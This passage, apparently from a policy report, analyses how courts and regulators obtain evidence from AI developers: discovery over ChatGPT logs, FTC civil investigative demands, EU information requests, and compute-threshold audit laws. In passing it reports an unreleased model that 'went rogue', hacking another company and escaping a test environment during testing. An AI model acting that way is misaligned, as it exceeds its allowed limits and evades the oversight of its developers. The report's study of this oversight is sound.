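OpenAI seems to be right about this. A company's offer is weak evidence of what a court would impose on a company that refuses, though it shows that a developer can hand over millions of records. The samples may also be measured in different units. OpenAI describes Anthropic's records as queries and responses, while each ChatGPT log is a whole conversation that can contain many of both. Twenty million logs may therefore reveal much more than four times as much as Anthropic's records.

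According to OpenAI, the November order did not discuss proportionality. Wang addressed it in December, when she found that production would place a "minimal burden" on OpenAI and its users. By then OpenAI had already begun de-identifying the whole sample, and she asked why the company would pay for that if it had never intended to produce all of it. OpenAI answered that it always de-identifies customers' conversations before analysing their content.

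### What happened after the order

The publishers received the sample on 15 December 2025, but OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. In their motion for sanctions, the publishers report that Wang called the material "unusable" at a hearing in January (News Plaintiffs, 2026). De-identification can evidently remove too much for the examiner to use the material, even if it removes less than users might wish.

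In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The first sample brings the total to 108 million, which probably explains reports in April of a production of more than 100 million. The new logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. If an examiner mixes logs from before and after such a change, the average may describe neither period, so the choice of dates can matter more than the number of logs.

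The publishers moved for sanctions on 9 July, alleging that OpenAI misled them and the court for two years about its ability to search its training data and chat logs. In September 2024, OpenAI said it lacked tools to search the training data efficiently. The court then had the publishers inspect the data themselves on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. In May 2025, OpenAI engineer Vincent Monaco declared under oath that the company would have to design a custom system to search a large set of logs for specific content.

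The publishers say that Monaco's later testimony contradicts this, and that OpenAI already had a searchable set of 78 million de-identified conversations. They learned about the set when the court made Monaco testify a second time in April 2026, six weeks after the period for gathering evidence had ended. OpenAI had told them that the search tool they identified did not do what they had asked for, and that the 78 million conversations came from the same data as the sample. The public version of the motion blacks out most of Monaco's answers, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the contradiction is. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

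If the publishers are right, the parties spent months negotiating a sample because they believed OpenAI could not search its logs. An examiner who requests an inventory of records should therefore ask that it list the developer's search tools, and question an engineer about them before agreeing to a sample size.

The motion also alleges that OpenAI replaced about 10 per cent of the logs the publishers had selected. It replaced more than a million because it had deleted the originals, and 731,402 because of a processing error. In May 2025, Wang had ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise delete. The publishers say the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question, which is one way it obtained their articles.

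A larger sample cannot correct this sort of bias. Suppose, for illustration, that the publishers' original selection contained 1,200 relevant logs, 360 of them in the missing tenth. The other 18 million logs would contain 840, and replacements similar to those logs would add about 93. The new total of 933 is 22 per cent too low, but the usual formula would still give a margin of error of about 6 per cent, because it measures only random sampling error and assumes that every log had the same chance of selection.

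The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all, and to find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" reproduction of their work. These remain the publishers' allegations. Rijo reports that the parties were still waiting for a fair use ruling at the start of November 2026.

### Arguments about what counts as an algorithm

In other technology cases, the parties have fought over definitions before arguing about how much material to produce. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025) draws on about 140 documents from ten lawsuits and describes repeated disagreement over terms such as "algorithmic tool" and "recommendation". In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a civil-rights suit about the insurer's handling of claims, the plaintiffs wanted records from software vendors whose tools, they said, helped flag possible fraud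 and complicated claims. State Farm disputed their definition of an algorithmic tool and argued that the request went beyond the first phase of discovery.

A CV-screening vendor could raise the same objection by calling its keyword filter a simple rule rather than an algorithm. The examiner can avoid most of that argument by describing the software by what it does, for instance as anything that scores, ranks, filters or flags applicants.

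In a case about Google's location records, the plaintiffs wanted "location information" to include anything stored in a Google system that revealed or implied where a user had been. Google wanted to limit it to data explicitly linked to a user's account. The court adopted the broad definition for only two of the plaintiffs' written questions. That may be a sensible way to handle a broad term, because a definition that is manageable for answering a question can be far too burdensome when it determines which files a company must produce.

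Courts have also limited requests by feature and date. In the litigation over teenagers' alleged addiction to social media, Meta offered documents from 2015 onwards, and from 2008 for searches about specific features. The court instead set separate start dates for different features, including 2006 for Facebook's news feed and 2009 for algorithmic recommendations. When Snap warned in the same litigation that one more search term might crash its document system, the court ordered Snap to get statements from its vendor confirming the burden.

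The smallest sample came from *Griffith v. TikTok*, a case about data TikTok collected from non-users through other companies' websites. The court ordered TikTok to produce the raw data from one day, 14 March 2024, and records of how it processed that data over the next two weeks. One day's traffic can show what a system collects and where the data goes, but it provides little evidence of whether the practice changed. The plaintiffs later sought sanctions because TikTok kept deleting such data after 14 days. The court refused, noting that they had given no reason to think the deleted data differed materially from the sample.

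### Whether companies can keep their models out of court

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Mahon Scoles (2026) reviews the existing rulings on access to AI and algorithms and concludes that the ordinary discovery rules have coped well with the new technology. Commentators fear that when a landlord uses software to choose tenants, a rejected applicant will never learn how it works because the developer will call the model a trade secret. Mahon Scoles argues that this fear is overstated and that plaintiffs in housing discrimination cases should be able to get the information they need if they plan properly. The federal Fair Housing Act helps them because it covers anyone who engages in the prohibited conduct, which can include the developer as well as the landlord.

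The disputes that the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes support a more cautious version of her argument. Plaintiffs may get enough to prove their case but never see the most informative document, or see it only after a long and expensive fight. Judges do order companies to produce sensitive material. One court ordered TikTok to produce all current and historical source code for handling non-users' data, though the plaintiffs complained that TikTok then offered only a restricted inspection at a site in Los Angeles. But in *Mobley v. Workday*, the age-discrimination suit over hiring software, the court let Workday withhold audits its lawyers had commissioned of its candidate-matching tool. State Farm sought to keep statistics on its policyholders out of the first phase of discovery.

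Discovery rulings also come mostly from cases that survived a motion to dismiss. Mahon Scoles considers that stage harder than discovery. The plaintiff must allege enough facts to make discrimination plausible, and she has to find those facts without any power to demand documents. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a tenant can challenge a policy whose unequal effect arises from existing demographic patterns. In some parts of the country, a rejected tenant could therefore lose before a judge considers how much of the model she may see.

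## What a regulator may demand without a lawsuit

A regulator can often demand documents from a company without first filing a complaint. It can do so to find out whether anything is wrong, sometimes before anyone has been harmed, and a court gets involved only if the company resists. A litigant usually has to file a complaint before demanding documents, and a judge settles any dispute about how much the other side must produce. Many examinations of AI systems are more like a regulator's inquiry than a lawsuit, because they start with a worry rather than an accusation.

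US agencies can use administrative subpoenas to demand documents or testimony without asking a court first. Zambrano (2020), in *Discovery as Regulation*, cites a Justice Department count of about 335 separate powers to issue these subpoenas.

### The *Morton Salt* test

The Supreme Court set the test for these demands in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices. When it later told them to report how they had complied, they objected that it was fishing for evidence. The Court sided with the FTC and held that a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. Justice Robert Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects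 the law is being broken "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not."

An agency can meet all of these requirements fairly easily. To show authority, it needs only a plausible argument that the law covers the company, even in the strictest courts. One appeals court said it would enforce a workplace-safety subpoena against the gun maker Sturm, Ruger unless the agency's claim of authority was "obviously apocryphal", and it enforced the subpoena. Judges mostly defer to the agency on relevance. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, the Supreme Court refused to require probable cause, the level of suspicion police need for a search warrant. But it said judges should not enforce a summons meant to harass someone or to pressure them in a different dispute.

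The investigation in *McLane v. EEOC* (2017) did start from a complaint. A woman who had spent eight years in a physically demanding warehouse job at McLane, a distribution company, lost her job after she returned from maternity leave and failed a strength test three times. She complained of sex discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. McLane gave the agency other workers' scores and sex but withheld their names and contact details. The trial judge thought the EEOC didn't need those details to decide whether the test discriminated. An appeals court considered the question afresh and disagreed.

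The Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have overturned the trial judge only for an abuse of discretion, because these decisions depend heavily on the facts of each demand. When the case went back, the appeals court found that the judge had abused his discretion by taking too narrow a view of relevance. It was enough that the EEOC might learn something from talking to the other workers.

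If the applicant who suspects a CV-screening tool of age discrimination complained to the EEOC, the agency could try to get other applicants' scores and contact details in the same way. It may not need her complaint, because it can open an age-discrimination investigation on its own initiative, whereas it can demand evidence of race or sex discrimination only if that evidence is relevant to a formal charge. The vendor might object that the law covers employers rather than software companies, but the EEOC could plausibly answer that the vendor acted as the employers' agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court let applicants pursue Workday on that theory.

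### Which of the six factors drop out

A company that cannot dispute a demand's relevance can still argue that it imposes an undue burden. This is the main limit on agency subpoenas, but it gives a large company little protection. In *NLRB v. AJD* (2015), the federal labour board was investigating violations at McDonald's franchises. The party resisting the subpoenas objected that it would have to produce 160,000 pages at a cost of more than $1 million, when its maximum liability was $50,000. The court enforced the subpoenas because nobody had shown that the business couldn't handle the cost.

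In discovery, a cost at least 20 times the amount at stake would be a serious argument against a request. Most of the six factors in Rule 26 either disappear or shrink when an agency is asking:

| Discovery factor | Its role when a court reviews an agency subpoena |
|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | Drops out, because the agency chooses which lawful inquiries to pursue |
| Amount in controversy | Drops out almost entirely, as in *AJD* |
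| Relative access to information | Drops out as a separate test, because courts expect the company to hold the information |
| Resources | Survives, but only as a question about what the company can bear |
| Importance of the discovery | Shrinks to reasonable relevance |
| Burden against benefit | Survives as undue burden, with much less attention to the benefit |

The legal limit depends on the size of the company and hardly at all on how dangerous its system is or how much the agency would learn. A small CV-tool vendor might defeat a broad demand by showing that it would have to stop work for a month to comply, but a leading AI laboratory could hardly say the same about any search of its documents, even a pointless one. An agency that wants its demands to be proportionate therefore has to decide for itself whether the danger and the likely findings justify them.

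### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so the FTC did not need that incident to start.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena an agency can use before any lawsuit. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to reporters but would say little else (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and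 OpenAI over safety incidents*). Anthropic's stock-market filing lists similar subjects and adds product safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026).

The agency is using its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It needs only "reason to believe" that the recipient of a demand has relevant information, and a commissioner must sign the demand under a resolution of the full commission. Zambrano notes that a newspaper article or an employee's tip can be enough to start an investigation. The resolutions can be very broad. In November 2023 the commissioners approved one that authorised demands in investigations of AI products and services for ten years.

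It makes sense for the FTC's staff to request marketing materials and incident records together for a deception case. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, so the staff can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its records showed at the time. If a small vendor advertised its CV tool as free of bias, they could do the same on a smaller scale by comparing its brochure with its test results.

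It is less clear that consumer law covers an unreleased model that hacks another company during a test, since no consumer had bought the model. But a developer would probably lose if it used that argument to resist a demand for information. The FTC can plausibly say that a developer's record of incidents affects whether its public claims about safety are true, and *Morton Salt* requires little more. The argument would have a better chance if the FTC later sued.

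Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have contested the FTC's demands in October. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency. Under the FTC's rules, a company first discusses the demand with agency staff and normally has 20 days to petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. The FTC publishes those petitions, but the October news coverage mentions none. A company that still refuses faces no penalty until the FTC persuades a federal court to order compliance. Most bargaining over scope therefore happens in private, and outsiders cannot tell how much the FTC has narrowed a demand.

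Anthropic has complained about the attention in its IPO filing, though not in court. The filing warns investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's stance on AI safety, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). On 26 October, the day the filing became public, the FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) suggests that this bears out the warning, but also quotes the FTC as having sent such demands to people at other AI companies, without naming them. Together, these facts are weak evidence of the bad faith a court would want to see before refusing to enforce a subpoena. The filing also says the investigation could cause significant costs and force Anthropic to change the design of its models.

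The FTC plans to send demands to outside AI organisations as well. An evaluator's files could be very useful, because they are among the few records about a model not written by its developer. But a demand that OpenAI's lawyers can handle might occupy much of a small evaluator's staff for weeks. Evaluators who expect such demands may also keep fewer notes, and developers may share less with them.

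### Giving reasons and protecting private files in the EU

The European Commission has to explain its demands for information more fully than a US agency does. In competition cases, Regulation 1/2003 lets it require companies to supply "all necessary information". A formal decision must state its legal basis and purpose, and a company that ignores it risks a fine of up to 1 per cent of its turnover. The company can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but normally has to comply while it waits for a ruling. These cases are relevant to AI partly because the AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over providers of general-purpose models.

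*HeidelbergCement v. Commission* (2016) arose from a suspected cartel among cement makers. The European Commission inspected their offices in 2008 and 2009, opened formal proceedings in 2010, and in March 2011 sent HeidelbergCement a very long questionnaire about ten years of transactions in 12 countries. The decision requesting this information described the suspected offences only in general terms, such as market-sharing and price coordination in cement and related products. The company said it could not tell why the Commission needed the answers.

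The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the decision because its reasons were too short, vague and generic. An investigator may be vague at the start, when it knows little, but it has to explain more as it learns more. By March 2011 the Commission had been investigating for more than two years and had questioned the companies several times, so it should have been able to say what it suspected. By the time of the ruling, HeidelbergCement had already had to answer the questions, and the Commission had dropped the cartel case in 2015 for lack of evidence.

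The Court annulled the questionnaire because the reasons given for it were poor, so it did not decide whether the questionnaire was too burdensome. *Meta Platforms Ireland v. Commission* (2023) concerned volume more directly. The Commission was investigating how Facebook used data, and in 2020 it ordered the company to hand over every internal document that matched a list of search terms. Some were ordinary phrases, including "big question" and "not good for us". Meta argued that the terms would capture many irrelevant documents, some containing employees' medical details and other private information.

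The General Court, which hears such challenges first, rejected Meta's case. It asked whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the documents would help it decide whether Meta had broken the law. It also assessed the search terms one by one, and because Meta had made specific arguments about only some of them, the others stood. A developer that objects to a list of search terms should therefore object to each term and, if it can, count the documents each one returns. US judges expect much the same from parties in discovery.

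Private documents went into a virtual data room, a secure online space where people can read files under supervision. As few Commission investigators as possible could enter, with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present. The lawyers could comment before the investigators added a document to the case file, and a senior official in the Commission's competition department settled any remaining disagreements. The General Court found that this protected privacy well enough. But the Commission adopted the arrangement only after the court's president ordered something like it in October 2020, at Meta's request, so judicial oversight was useful even though Meta lost the case. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice, so anyone relying on the 2023 judgment should check how that appeal ended.

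### Whether discovery is already a form of regulation

Zambrano thinks litigants and regulators differ less than they seem to. Congress relies on private lawsuits to enforce many laws. Private plaintiffs bring 98 per cent of the suits under the main federal law against employment discrimination, while the Labor Department investigates fewer than 1 per cent of the employers covered by the minimum-wage law each year. In those areas, he argues, discovery is an outsourced agency subpoena. With either, the requester can demand documents without a judge's prior approval, and the company usually pays to produce them. French discrimination law, by contrast, goes largely unenforced because plaintiffs cannot compel employers to hand over evidence.

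On this view, a judge deciding how much discovery to allow should consider the needs of the law and the industry as well as those of the case. The amount in controversy would matter less, and the judge would ask whether an agency investigation of the same conduct would cost more than discovery. Zambrano's best example is a suit by Disney's shareholders over $140 million the company paid a departing executive. Disney won, so the usual standard would count the 9,000 pages of transcripts as a waste, but Disney and other companies changed how their boards worked after reading what the suit revealed.

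Critics object that private lawyers choose cases for profit and are not accountable to voters, so they may bring too many suits and demand too much. Zambrano replies that agencies also seek large penalties, which bring them bigger budgets and better reputations. Plaintiffs, unlike agencies, must also survive a motion to dismiss before they get any documents, and a company can respond to a plaintiff, but not to the FTC, with burdensome requests of its own. This is a good answer to the charge that litigants are greedier than regulators, but it does not show that litigants will investigate the right things. The publishers suing OpenAI have spent years on chat logs because they want to prove copying, and their case gives them no reason to ask how an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

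Martin Redish, a procedure scholar, makes the more basic objection that courts that use lawsuits to regulate exceed the authority Congress gave them to write procedural rules. Zambrano leaves that debate aside and limits his claim about legitimacy to statutes that Congress chose to have private plaintiffs enforce. His claim therefore doesn't cover ordinary injury suits under state law, including some of the lawsuits over harm from chatbots, although he thinks discovery in such suits may affect companies in much the same way.

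Zambrano admits that it may be impossible to measure whether discovery produces the right amount of regulation. The Disney example also depends on other companies being able to read the evidence. In the OpenAI litigation, a protective order covers the chat logs, and much of an engineer's testimony is blacked out in the public version of the sanctions motion. Discovery can still deter a developer that fears exposure in court, but its competitors learn little if they can't read the evidence.

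### What to put in place of the complaint and the judge

Much of the discovery test would still help a regulator decide what to ask for, even where no court would require the regulator to apply it. The regulator can weigh the value of each request against its burden, and start by asking for an inventory or a sample. Relative access to information matters even more than in a lawsuit, because a regulator looking for unknown dangers may have only what the developer gives it.

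As in an audit, the likely harm from missing a fault can stand in for the amount in controversy. In place of a complaint, a regulator could state the danger it is worried about, the model versions and dates it wants to cover, and the decision that depends on the answers. *HeidelbergCement* suggests that this statement should become more specific as the regulator learns more. A first letter might say only that the regulator wants to know how the developer's agents behave in tests. After six months of answers, a further request should identify the incident or safeguard that prompted it.

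Without a lawsuit, a judge's review of the regulator's demands is hard to replace. A company can go to court, but Zambrano notes that most prefer to cooperate because they will have to deal with the same regulator again, and that those that do object almost never win. So someone outside the investigating team should review a large demand before it goes out and hear the company's objections afterwards. The official who settled disputes over Meta's data room is only a partial model, because that official worked for the same department as the investigators. An AI regulator would do better with a reviewer who does not report to the head of the investigation and knows enough engineering to assess a company's claim that a search would take months.

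## Deciding which developers to examine: compute and revenue thresholds

A regulator has to choose which companies to examine, as does a legislature that wants to make audits compulsory, whereas a judge examines a company that a plaintiff has already sued. Laws aimed at the most capable AI models usually use a compute threshold as the first filter. Legal duties begin above a set amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

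The main advantage of compute as a threshold is that a developer can estimate it before a training run starts. Nobody can test a model until it exists, or count its users until after its release. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a more capable model can do more damage, so legislators use compute as a proxy for the stakes. Neither step always holds. The resulting errors are tolerable if the threshold only decides which developers to question first, but much less so if nobody ever examines the developers below it.

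### Estimating training compute

Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter per token of training data. A parameter is a single weight, and a token is a word or part of a word. To process a token, the model performs roughly two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore uses about 6ND operations.

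Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵. Meta released models of roughly these sizes in 2024. The smaller is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the larger is well above it, but neither reaches the 10²⁶ that US states use. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the EU threshold and 1.1 trillion to reach the US states' threshold.

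Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only these active parameters. The formula also works badly for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process rewards the good ones. It is better to calculate the compute for that kind of training from the hardware used. For example, 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations if they run for 70 days at 40 per cent of capacity.

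Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, uses both methods, and estimates compute from benchmark scores when a developer publishes too little for either. A regulator could ask for both sets of figures and compare them. If the chip records imply twice as much compute as the formula does, the developer may have left part of the training out of its estimate, or the chips may have been idle more than the regulator assumed. Usually, though, the developer calculates the compute itself and decides from the result whether the law applies to it.

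### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and gives the European Commission more power over those models. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable of these models. Under Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

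Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can contest the presumption in that notification by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class. The provider has to supply the evidence, like a party that claims undue burden in a US court.

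The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission can therefore add a capable model trained with less compute to the class, but only if it notices the model.

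The Commission changes the threshold by adopting a delegated act, secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware have made the figure outdated. The current figure dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, and that the Commission had made no commitment.

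Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a proxy for what people do not yet know about these models. Although this is a criticism, it also suggests a reasonable use for the 10²⁵ compute threshold. A regulator that doesn't know how dangerous a model is has good reason to ask questions about it, but not yet to assume the worst.

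### The American line at 10²⁶, with a revenue test

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three laws cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has since used the same two thresholds in a whistleblower protection law.

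Among the discovery factors, compute is a proxy for the importance of the issues and revenue for the resources of the party that has to respond. Illinois scales its duties accordingly. All frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, send the state summaries of risks from their internal use of models, and pay for an annual audit. A company with a 10²⁶ model and $400 million in revenue does not have to pay for an audit, however worrying the model is.

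The revenue test is easy to apply because companies already keep accounts, but revenue is a poor measure of an AI developer's resources. A developer can raise billions of dollars from investors and spend most of it on training before it sells anything.

Lawyers don't entirely agree on New York's thresholds. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs, a test that Wilson Sonsini's comparison does not mention. This test would make little difference at first. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, already above the threshold. But if computing became half as expensive, the same model would cost about $69 million and fall outside the law, despite having the same abilities.

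### The audit duty in Illinois

Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to have one every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, the reports on new models and the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control.

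Much of the audit checks whether the developer has kept its own promises. The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, tests for them, protects its unreleased weights and responds to incidents. But the developer chooses the thresholds and the tests, so a developer that promised little will pass more easily.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although nobody has yet settled them for frontier AI. It must also have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

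The Act gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This resembles the discovery factor of how much the material would help. If the developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the auditor needs the test records and probably an hour with the people who ran the tests, but may not need the weights. If the developer promises that only a few named employees can copy the weights, the auditor needs the access logs.

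The Act does not say who decides what is reasonably necessary when the developer and the auditor disagree. A developer that refused too much could arguably be fined for failing to have the required audit, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But only the attorney general can sue, and would first have to learn of the refusal. The auditor may be unable to report it, because the Act allows the developer to impose confidentiality requirements.

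The developer may impose other security protocols. It can make the auditor read everything on its premises, forbid copying or removing documents, and restrict note-taking. The restriction on notes seems the most troublesome, since an auditor with thin notes will struggle to defend a finding if the developer disputes it months later.

The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. If there were material deviations, it must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor must name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the nature of the information they reviewed. The description of the information is the most useful for judging whether the audit went deep enough, because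 an auditor who read only policies must disclose that. The lead auditor signs the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

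State officials may never see the full report. The Act lets them request it only "with redactions", and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to more. Legislators do seem to have expected the state to obtain some full reports, because they exempted any in its possession from the freedom of information law. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the attorney general might get one through a lawsuit. But the attorney general needs grounds to sue, and the developer could have redacted the passage that contains the best grounds.

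### Proposals for a federal audit

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which used the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies above the threshold would have had to hire federally licensed "independent verification organizations". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that these organizations would have audited developers twice a year, and again whenever the responsible federal director asked, and sent their reports to that director. The draft also contained a three-year restriction on state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

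The two representatives followed it in July with a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and sorts the developers above it by both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

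Each tier would add duties to those of the tier below. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to report safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. A large developer would also need an annual compliance audit and would send the federal government a redacted copy, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted materials at any time. The verifier would assess whether the company's precautions are adequate, not just whether the company follows its own framework. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

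Counting spending as well as revenue is better than counting revenue alone. But a company has to meet both tests to qualify as large, so a laboratory with no product or revenue would avoid the audit even if it spent $5 billion on training, unless an affiliate had enough revenue.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. If Congress passed it in this form, the first Illinois audits might never happen. Even without preemption, SB 315 already lets a developer meet Illinois's requirements, including audits, by complying with a federal law that the state has recognised as equivalent.

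OpenAI supports the proposed federal audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Illinois therefore has the only frontier audit requirement in US law, although Virginia has ordered a study of licensed verifiers.

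| Law or bill | Compute line | Test of the company's size | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, rebuttable | None | No fixed annual audit |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year in revenue | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The same; Levi and colleagues add a compute-cost test | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year in revenue | Annual, from 2028 |
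| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Annual for large developers; continuing assessment for very large ones |

### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. That count appears to date from around mid-2025, so the number is almost certainly higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

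There is no settled count of models above the 10²⁶ threshold, but Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The researchers warned that this rapid growth could make the threshold difficult to administer after a few years. Models that developers keep for internal use would add to these totals, and outsiders have no reliable way to count them.

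Growth on this scale is a bigger problem for the EU than for Illinois. The Commission classifies models one at a time, so 200 models would mean 200 notifications and perhaps dozens of arguments about exceptions. Illinois requires one audit a year from each company, so if 15 companies made those 200 models, there would be only 15 audits a year, though each auditor would have more models to cover and would probably have to sample them.

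### What compute fails to measure

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* for using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but advised against using it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. The same year, Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds would probably fail. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold.

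Technical developments since then have mostly supported Hooker's description of the problem, while legislators have mostly adopted Heim and Koessler's answer. Researchers led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a wide margin of uncertainty. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months (8 × log₂ 10). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, competed with leading American models but used only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training, an estimate based on its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

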